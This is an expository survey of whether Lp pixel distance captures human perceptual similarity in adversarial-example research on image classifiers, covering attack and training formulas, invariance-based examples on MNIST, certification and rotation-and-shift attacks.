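# Lp distance and human perceptual similarity as measures of imperceptible change

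## What an imperceptibility bound is for, and how Lp distance became the standard one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model errs on it, while a person would still judge it as before. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers need a rule for which alterations count, and they usually set a cap on the Lp distance, a measure of how far apart the pixel values of two pictures are. The cap stands in for a judgement about human vision, namely that two pictures closer than the cap should look the same to a person. They often do, but pictures with a small Lp distance between them can look different, and pictures with a large one can look alike. How well the cap matches human judgement also depends heavily on what "look the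 same" means.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the field's standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and calculated, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would push GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, towards an error. They then moved every value one small step in that direction. The step was 0.007 in the network's units, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon (*Adversarial Examples*, 2017, a review of attacks and defences), but to a person it looks like the same panda.

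If the panda photograph had been replaced with one of a gibbon, the network would have answered "gibbon" and been right. The bound exists to rule that case out. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) gives a definition that does so directly: the altered image's true label, as a human expert would determine it, must match the original's, and the model's answer must differ from that label. But an attack may try a great many candidate images, too many for an expert to label each one, whereas a distance takes microseconds to compute.

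So the common definition puts a distance where the expert was. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state it as three conditions on a classifier $F$, an original image $x$ of class $c_x$ and an altered image $x'$:

$$F(x) = c_x \;\wedge\; F(x') \neq c_x \;\wedge\; D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

The model labels the original image correctly but gives the altered image a different label, and the distance $D$ between the two images is at most ε, the budget. The formula has no term for a human observer, so only the choice of $D$ and ε can connect it to human sight.

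### Measuring the distance between two images

For images with $d$ pixel values each, the Lp distance is

$$\|x - x'\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - x'_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The most common Lp distances are L2, L∞ and L0. L2 is Euclidean distance. L∞, the limit as $p$ grows, is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ bound lets an attacker change every pixel as long as no value changes by more than the bound. L0 is by convention the number of pixels or values that changed, regardless of how much. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels, while Sharif and colleagues count individual colour values, so L0 figures for the same change can differ between papers by up to a factor of three.

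The three measures disagree sharply about which changes are large. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and compare turning one black pixel white with shifting every value in the image by 8/255:

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

The changes are practically equal in L2 distance. The single dot is the largest possible change in L∞ distance and the smallest possible in L0.

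A typical L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, about 3% of the range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and Borji still used it in examples five years later. For MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, the 2017 paper allowed 0.3, nearly a third of the way from black to white.

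### How attacks and defences use the budget

An attack can treat distance as the thing to minimise, looking for the nearest image that the model gets wrong. More often it fixes ε in advance and looks for the most damaging image within reach. The method behind the panda, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

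Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters θ does worse on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. Projected gradient descent, the stronger method that Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back inside the budget after each one. With L∞ this is easy, because each value can be clipped separately.

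Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change δ within the permitted set $S$ that increases the current network's loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the changed inputs, and the two steps alternate throughout training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried with a budget of 0.3. The two lower figures measure accuracy only against changes inside $S$.

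The label $y$ in that formula belongs to the original image, and training applies it to every altered copy. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed this, writing that the procedure replaces a human labeller with a heuristic that "copies labels from nearby points". The budget restricts what an attacker can do, but a defender who trains this way also uses it to assume that every image within ε of the original deserves the same label. If that assumption is false, the network learns wrong labels.

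### How the convention formed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change with the smallest L2 length that would give an image a chosen wrong label. In one set of assorted photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every changed image "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065. They reasoned that a change too small to see does not normally alter what an image shows, so a model that changes its answer must be at fault. They offered the pictures themselves, in print and online, as evidence that the changes were invisible.

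One of the paper's comparisons should have raised doubts about judging a change by its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, chosen to make the network fail, reduced its accuracy to zero. For the network, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. The paper did not test whether the same was true for people.

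Goodfellow and colleagues moved to L∞ a year later. They argued that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that in any one value. L∞ also suited their explanation of why the attacks work. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by ε can shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ distance stays at ε.

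The precision argument is good, but it concerns sensors and file formats, and it covers changes only up to one step in 255. The same paper used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, roughly 64 steps. The justification, given in a footnote, is that the digits are essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered ones without difficulty. But a digit can remain perfectly legible after a glaring change. The meaning of ε had shifted from "nobody can see it" for the panda to "nobody would misread it" for the digits, while the notation stayed the same.

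By 2016 the L0, L2 and L∞ norms were all in use. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had argued for L0. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three, because earlier work had used them and because the defence they were attacking was claimed to be secure under two of them. They relied on previous suggestions that Lp norms approximate human perceptual distance reasonably well, but acknowledged that no metric measures it perfectly and left the search for a better one to others. Mądry and colleagues also wanted the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity. They called the L∞ ball a natural notion that others had recently studied, and described more comprehensive notions as an important direction for future research. They also tested their MNIST network under L2 budgets up to 4.5, and remarked that changes of that size could confuse a person.

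Most of these authors knew that the norm was a placeholder, but later papers often dropped the caveat. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel p-norms in their attacks. Of the 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, 50% used it because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may add any change with an Lp norm up to ε. These counts show that hardly anyone had checked whether the norm matches human perception, at least up to 2019, but not that it is a bad match.

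Engineers who work on image quality had already checked how well L2 distance matches perceived damage. They traditionally measured damage from compression or transmission by mean squared error, which is the square of the L2 distance divided by the number of values, so for images of a given size the two measures rank distortions identically. Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik criticised mean squared error in *Mean squared error: Love it or leave it?* (2009), four years before Szegedy and colleagues began minimising L2. With colleagues, they had already published an alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), in 2004. Gilmer and colleagues reprint one of Wang and Bovik's pictures, in which several versions of an image at the same L2 distance from the original range from nearly identical to badly spoiled.

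### Three senses of "the same"

Anyone who objects that Lp distance fails to track what people see needs to specify which human judgement they mean, because there are at least three. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish them by asking what a real attacker would need.

An altered image is indistinguishable from the original if a person shown both cannot tell them apart. It is unsuspicious if a person shown only the altered image does not think that anyone has modified it. And it is label-preserving if a person gives it the same class as the original, whether or not the change is visible. (Gilmer and colleagues use a stricter notion, "content-preserving", under which a picture of a particular person must remain a picture of that person.)

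Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter must let viewers follow the fight, but the changes can be as visible as the streamer likes, because viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. A person on a watch list who walks past a camera and a guard needs a disguise that looks like an ordinary face, but the guard has no original to compare it with. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need a change to be indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling case. An attacker may well prefer a subtler change, since it could go undetected for longer, but will use a cruder one if necessary. This weakens the security argument for the convention, because indistinguishability is the sense of imperceptibility that a small Lp budget fits best. It matters much less for research that uses adversarial examples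 to study how networks differ from human vision, where the panda is interesting because nothing seems to have changed.

The senses of "imperceptible" can't simply be ranked from strictest to loosest. Indistinguishable images will get the same label. But an image can keep its label despite a visible red tint, and a clean photograph of a different animal raises no suspicion even though its label has changed.

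### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Whichever sense one picks, a distance rule can fail to match it in two ways. Sharif and colleagues write $C$ for the condition $D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$. $C$ is necessary for perceptual similarity if every image that looks like $x$ satisfies it, and sufficient if every image that satisfies it looks like $x$.

If $C$ is not necessary, some images outside the budget still look like the original. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. People would barely notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change in any Lp distance. An attacker who searches only inside the budget will miss such images, and a defender who trains only inside it gets no assurance about them. The defender may then report that a model is robust when a slight shift can still fool it.

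If instead $C$ is not sufficient, the budget admits images that do not look like the original. An attacker may then count a picture as a success even though any onlooker would notice the change, or even though it now really shows something else, in which case the model's "error" is the right answer. The defender is worse off, because adversarial training keeps the old label for a picture that now shows something else and so trains the network to label it differently than people would. Sharif and colleagues compare this to poisoning the model, and their experiments looked for such cases by having people label small images.

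Lowering ε excludes more of the images that look different from the original, but also more of those that look the same. Raising it admits more of both, up to a point. Mądry and colleagues mention that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. Combining two measures is of limited help, because requiring an image to pass both caps still excludes everything that either cap wrongly excluded, while requiring it to pass only one still admits everything that either wrongly admitted.

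Sen and colleagues turned the convention into a claim that an experiment could refute. They suppose that, for some $p$, every image $x$ has a threshold $r(x)$ such that a typical observer sees no difference while the Lp distance is below $r(x)$ and notices one once the distance reaches it. Psychologists call this threshold the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that an observer reports seeing. If the claim held, keeping the Lp distance below $r(x)$ would be both necessary and sufficient for indistinguishability. The claim is less restrictive than ordinary practice because it lets the threshold vary from image to image, whereas a budget of 8/255 applies equally to a clear sky and to dense leaves.

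A JND depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to look closely, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. It also differs from what Sharif and colleagues measured, since their participants saw single images and said what each one showed. People notice small changes to a normal-sized photograph well before they would label it differently, so a budget can allow visible changes that don't affect the label people give.

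## What the mathematics shows about pixel distance and class boundaries

Part of the mismatch between pixel distance and human judgement follows from the formula itself, before anyone shows a picture to a person. The formula adds up one term for each pixel value, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Write δ for the difference image $x' - x$, and let π rearrange its entries in any way at all. Then

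$$\|\pi(\delta)\|_p = \|\delta\|_p$$

Rearranging the entries of the difference image also leaves the L∞ distance unchanged, because the largest entry is still the largest. The L0 distance stays the same too, as long as the three colour values of each pixel move together. An attacker could shuffle the pixels of the difference image, add the result to the original, and get an image at exactly the same distance from it, provided that no value leaves the range from 0 to 1.

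An Lp distance depends only on how many values change and by how much, not on where the changed pixels are or whether they form an edge, a letter or scattered specks. Borji objects that the norm treats all pixels alike, although those along edges or in salient regions matter more to people.

### Two examples on a small image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. Brightening every value by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of $\sqrt{3072 \times 0.1^2} = 5.54$. Raising all three colour values by 0.8 in only a 4 by 4 pixel patch changes 48 values and gives the same distance, $\sqrt{48 \times 0.8^2} = 5.54$. The first change only makes the picture slightly brighter, but the second can erase a small animal's dark eye if the patch covers it.

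L∞ distinguishes these two changes, but it doesn't account for where in the image a change occurs. Moving the patch from the eye to a dark corner of the background leaves every Lp distance unchanged.

L2 distance can also be large between images that look nearly the same. Shifting an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 3,072 values change by 1, so the L2 distance is $\sqrt{3072} = 55.43$, which Sharif and colleagues give as the maximum for an image of this size. A solid black square and a solid white one are the same distance apart. A person comparing the two striped images closely might notice that one starts with black and the other with white, but would not call them different pictures.

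| Change to a 32×32 colour image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 1,024 | 5.54 | 0.1 |
| 4×4 patch over an eye raised by 0.8 | 16 | 5.54 | 0.8 |
| The same patch in a dark corner | 16 | 5.54 | 0.8 |
| One-pixel stripes shifted by one pixel | 1,024 | 55.43 | 1.0 |

The stripes are an extreme case. Away from the borders, the squared L2 distance between an image and its one-pixel shift is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is small for a clear sky and much larger for fine grass. Researchers have also measured large distances after shifting and rotating real photographs.

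### Why no single budget avoids both errors

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that in general no value of ε works well enough for a defender. They assume a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, which returns the class that people would give to any image, or a "garbage" label ⊥ if people could not classify it. A model $f$ that classifies an image $x$ correctly can still fail near $x$ in two ways.

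A sensitivity-based adversarial example is the familiar kind, in which altering the image by no more than ε changes the model's answer but is assumed not to change the true label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this assumption subtle. In an invariance-based adversarial example, altering the image by no more than ε changes the true label to another proper class, but the model keeps its old answer.

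What decides between them is the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Tramèr and colleagues argue for the trade-off in prose, but the main part of their argument is easy to state as a theorem. If $f$ correctly labels $x$ as $y$ and gives the same answer everywhere within ε of $x$, and ε is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, then $f$ is wrong somewhere within ε of $x$.

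For the proof, let $x_2$ be the nearest image that people put in another class. It lies at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$, which is inside the budget, so $f(x_2) = f(x) = y$. But $\mathcal{O}(x_2)$ is not $y$, so $f$ is wrong at $x_2$. The proof holds for any $p$, any kind of model and any amount of training data, and also for distances other than Lp. It requires that people agree on a label for $x_2$ and that the model's output is constant across the ball. A certificate guarantees that the output is constant. Ordinary adversarial training only encourages this, so for a network without a certificate one has to test whether the error occurs.

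Even if ε is kept below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model can still misclassify images of the same class as $x$. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a notion of alignment. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. Lp distances are clearly not aligned, as the stripes and the erased eye suggest. So for some images $x$, an image $x_1$ of the same class is farther away than an image $x_2$ of another class. A budget small enough to exclude $x_2$ also excludes $x_1$, and training within that budget does nothing to stop the model from misclassifying $x_1$.

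The error is certain when the budget is too large but only possible when it is small, and a defender who also trains on shifted or rotated images may well avoid the small-budget error. The argument also does not rule out good classifiers. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error, but the usual robustness score would penalize it for changing its answer at $x_2$.

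An aligned distance would remove the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a distance, a classifier can store one example image per class and assign each new image to the class of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example is always from the right class, so the classifier is never wrong. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they get the same label and 1 otherwise.

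The lemma is less discouraging than it sounds, because alignment is a strict condition that requires every cat to be closer to a given cat than any dog is. The lemma also concerns only whether a change preserves the label. The 0-or-1 distance is perfectly aligned, but it would be useless for judging whether anyone could see a change, because it puts any two cats at distance 0.

The two failures can also occur in the same model. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), in which the same five researchers first made the argument, uses a task whose classes are two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still scores nearly 100% on test data. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere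 to the outer one by enlarging only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer does not change. An attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses, and enlarge the ignored ones to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. Testing with only one of these attacks would miss the errors that the other reveals.

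### Digits that change class inside the budget

Both papers tested the argument on MNIST, which in 2019 and 2020 was the only image dataset on which networks were robust to large Lp perturbations. The attack does not use the model. Starting from an 8, for example, it searches the training digits of other classes for the closest match, trying each digit with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and size changes of up to 50%. For an L∞ budget, it then moves each pixel of the 8 towards the closest match by at most ε. For L0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries copying only some of the clusters into the 8, and uses a generative network to select results that look like real digits. The successful L0 attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

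Tramèr and colleagues also made 50 altered digits by hand. One of the researchers edited test images in a program that enforced the budget, until each image seemed to show a different digit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new class.

| Attack on MNIST digits | Share that people assigned to a new class |
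|---|---|
| No change | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automated figures may be slightly too high. The 2019 paper has the same 55% and 21% in its table, but its text reports that only 48 and 14 digits out of 100 met the 70% rule. The higher figures perhaps come from a plurality of votes, which the researchers used to sort the images for testing models. Either way, some digits change class within 0.3, the limit that Mądry and colleagues had used.

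Models were then run on the digits that people had relabelled. The first column below is the usual robustness score, which counts the original label as correct. The other two columns show how often the models agreed with the new human labels. Binary-ABS is a defence that first reduces the image to black and white.

| Model | Usual score, L∞ attack at 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
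|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |

The models with the best robustness scores agreed with people least, but the agreement figures come from small sets of about 21 digits at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The undefended baseline is also unstable. In Jacobsen and colleagues' version, it agreed with people on none of the relabelled L∞ digits, so a defended network could not have done worse at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, in which agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above, although it had almost no resistance to ordinary attacks at 0.3.

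The clearest example is a certified model, an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 with a proof that its accuracy stays at 87% or more under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, in line with the proof. It agreed with people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on 12% of the handmade images. A model that never changed its answer would be expected to get the same scores, because people assigned a new class to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even when the change gives the image a new correct label.

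A network can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test images. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying the digit. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so this thresholding loses little information, and changes of just under 0.5 mostly disappear. But grey strokes slightly darker than the threshold can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, and the thresholding deletes those too.

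Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the general reason with a small model of how people collect datasets. The true class is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which is always +½ or −½. A second feature $x_2$ is +1 or −1, and in general it matches the class barely more often than chance. Collectors discard odd-looking examples, so in the cleaned dataset $x_2$ matches the class, say, 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ then scores 99%, even when an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99, because no change of that size flips the sign of $x_2$. But a change slightly over ½ can flip the sign of $x_1$ and with it the true class. The researchers suggest that the number of bright pixels is a feature like $x_2$ in MNIST. It is a poor predictor of whether a digit in general is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset.

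If that diagnosis is right, training on more varied digits should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the images during adversarial training, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved resistance to invariance-based examples without reducing resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) separates the two demands by dividing the images within the budget into those that keep the true label and those that do not. A model's answer should stay constant only within the first group, but sorting the images requires the oracle that the distance was meant to replace.

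### How far this carries beyond digits

The argument about $\varepsilon^*$ applies to any images, but the experiments cover 100 digits and another 50 made by hand. For photographs, the papers give examples. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture, at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, at 22. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, those distances equal a change of about 12 to 15 steps out of 255 in every value. Any L2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. Any dataset with small objects has the same problem, because replacing a small object changes few pixels, just as a 4-by-4 patch can erase an eye.

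L∞ budgets make it harder to erase an object, since no pixel value can change much, but a faint pattern over the whole image can still change what it shows. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which a pattern of size 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and another in which changes of 32/255 moved CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. Meanwhile, two groups were trying to train CIFAR-10 models to resist changes of 32/255. If they had fully succeeded, their models would have misclassified some of those images. The trade-off therefore exists for photographs at large budgets. At the usual 8/255, it depends on how many photographs have an $\varepsilon^*$ that small, which only people can determine.

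### The case for keeping Lp distance

Few defenders of Lp distance claim that it models human vision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, acknowledges that no norm models it perfectly, but treats norms as useful because each one defines a mathematically explicit threat model. In practice, attacks take little compute, robustness can be certified, scores can be compared, and the perturbation budget can be set small enough that the image's class does not change.

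Attacks are cheap because both of their basic operations have simple formulas. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the largest increase that a small change can produce is, to a first approximation,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

For L∞, the change that achieves this is the sign step behind the panda picture. Bringing an image back inside the budget is just as easy. L∞ requires only clipping, and L2 requires one multiplication to shrink the difference image to length ε. Adversarial training repeats these operations at every step for every image, so their simplicity saves considerable computation. Other measures can share this advantage. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and bound the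 angle instead. An angle is as easy to clip as a pixel value. They take this as a reason to value Lp methods, which carry over to such cases. That seems fair, but it supports the methods more than it supports measuring distance in pixels.

Mangal and colleagues emphasize certificates above their other reasons. A certificate covers every change within the budget ε, whereas a model that resists one attack may still fail against a stronger one. Their central theorem is that a model's accuracy under any attack within ε is at least its verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model is correct and its answer provably stays constant within ε. This holds because such an attack cannot change the model's answer on a certified input.

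That last step holds only if the true label cannot change either. The theorem assumes this, and Mangal and colleagues call the assumption mild. It is false on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, which is why 87% certified accuracy could coincide with 12% agreement on the handmade digits. Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning formally, and that if a second network judged it, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues' lemma gives this argument some support, but Mangal and colleagues' own theorem relies on the true label, which is just as hard to specify.

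Exact certification also takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete for deep networks, and Mangal and colleagues report that leading tools for certifying already trained networks can take up to five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases, even on a small network. Faster methods fail to certify some robust inputs, and those that rely on random sampling give guarantees that hold only with high probability. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) compared networks trained for provable robustness in different norms and found that a certificate for one norm generally does not carry over to another.

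Fixing the norm and ε makes scores comparable because two laboratories can test two models against the same set of changes, but the ranking depends on which norm they fix. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, the MNIST network trained against L∞ changes scored 92% under an L∞ attack at 0.3 and 0% under an L0 attack on 25 pixels. The network trained against L2 changes scored 1% and 40% under the same two attacks. A shared standard is still better than none, since without one researchers can choose the attack that makes their defence look best. But on MNIST the ranking by L∞ score was nearly the reverse of the ranking by agreement with people.

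That leaves the claim that the usual budgets are too small to change an image's class. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) used as a yardstick the average size of the smallest change that turns one training image into another of the opposite class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between the closest differently labelled images in each of four datasets. In L∞, the closest such training images were 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10, about seven times the budgets of 0.1 and 0.031 that they took as typical. In the other two datasets, they first had to exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images.

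They prove that such gaps allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. One such classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image changed by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that these datasets don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness.

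This result is compatible with that of Tramèr and colleagues because the two papers measure different distances. Yang and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest differently labelled image in the dataset, while $\varepsilon^*$ is the distance to the nearest image, in the dataset or not, that people would label differently. The nearest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, but changes of 0.3 gave some digits a new class. The nearest-class rule would keep the old label for all of these changed digits if the originals were among its examples. On CIFAR-10 the gap of 0.212 is 54/255, but Sharif and colleagues misled human labellers with changes of 25/255. Wide gaps between classes also do not guarantee that a distance is aligned. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) treats these as separate properties of a dataset, because an image can be far from every other class and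 still be closer to one of them than to many images in its own class.

Attacks limited to 8/255 usually leave an image's class clear. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) judged that 727 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images no longer clearly showed their class after an attack on its best model at that budget. But those 727 made up more than a quarter of the 2,629 images that the model got wrong, so such images matter more to the score as models improve. Changes of this size are also often visible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers picked out the altered images more than 80% of the time.

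The most persuasive argument for Lp distance is that it provides a minimum test of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, concedes that resisting Lp-bounded changes does not make a model safe against realistic attackers, but holds that a model which cannot resist them will almost certainly fail against such attackers too. The test is therefore informative mainly when a model fails it. It works as long as the budget ε stays below $\varepsilon^*$ for nearly all the test images, because beyond that point a changed answer may be correct. Jacobsen and colleagues, though critical of Lp robustness, also call it a useful benchmark task. Borji thinks even this claims too much for it, because years of work on bounded changes have kept researchers attached to kinds of model that may never be robust in the wider sense. It is still unsettled whether progress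 on the minimum test helps with anything else. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which Lp training also improved resistance to other changes, while Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced that resistance.

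## Rotations, translations and local warps: large pixel distance, same object

Rotating a photograph of a dog by ten degrees changes nearly every pixel value, but the picture still shows a dog. Small rotations and shifts are the clearest example of images that look alike but are far apart in Lp distance. They are also a fair test of whether training against bounded pixel changes helps with other kinds of change, since they can happen by accident, as when someone holds a camera slightly crooked.

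Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much damage such changes do to image classifiers. Their attacker may rotate an image about its centre by up to 30 degrees and then slide it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. That means 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to $(u', v')$, given by

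$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

where θ is the angle and $(\delta u, \delta v)$ the shift. The new positions rarely coincide with whole pixels, so the software interpolates between neighbours, and it fills the corners that the rotation empties with black. An L∞ attacker can choose 3,072 numbers for one CIFAR-10 image, but this attacker chooses only three.

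### Finding the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the angle and shifts. Grid search tests all 775 combinations of 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts. Worst-of-10 draws ten combinations at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Gradient search uses projected gradient descent, like the usual L∞ attack, but its 200 steps adjust the angle and shifts instead of the pixel values. It needs access to the network's internals, while the other methods need only the network's outputs.

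| Accuracy of a normally trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks (ResNets) for the photographs. Their accuracies are dated and don't show how current vision models, or models that take both pictures and text, respond to a tilted picture. At the time, the row for a single random change was perhaps the most worrying, because the CIFAR-10 network lost almost a third of its accuracy without any attacker.

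Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, grid search lowered the network's accuracy to 24.7% with rotations alone and to 66.2% with shifts alone. On MNIST, neither was very damaging by itself (71.0% for rotations and 89.8% for shifts), but together they lowered accuracy to 26.0%.

A shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame, so a network might fail because part of the object is missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on the padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content was not the main cause.

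Gradient search is the strongest general tool for finding pixel changes that fool a network, but when used to find rotations and translations, it did slightly less harm to the CIFAR-10 network than a single random rotation and translation. Engstrom and colleagues looked for the reason by plotting the loss against angle and shift for individual images. The plots have many separate peaks, most of them low, and a search that climbs from a random starting point usually stops on a low one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. This difficulty had not arisen with pixel changes, where Mądry and colleagues had found that nearly all the peaks a search reaches are about equally high.

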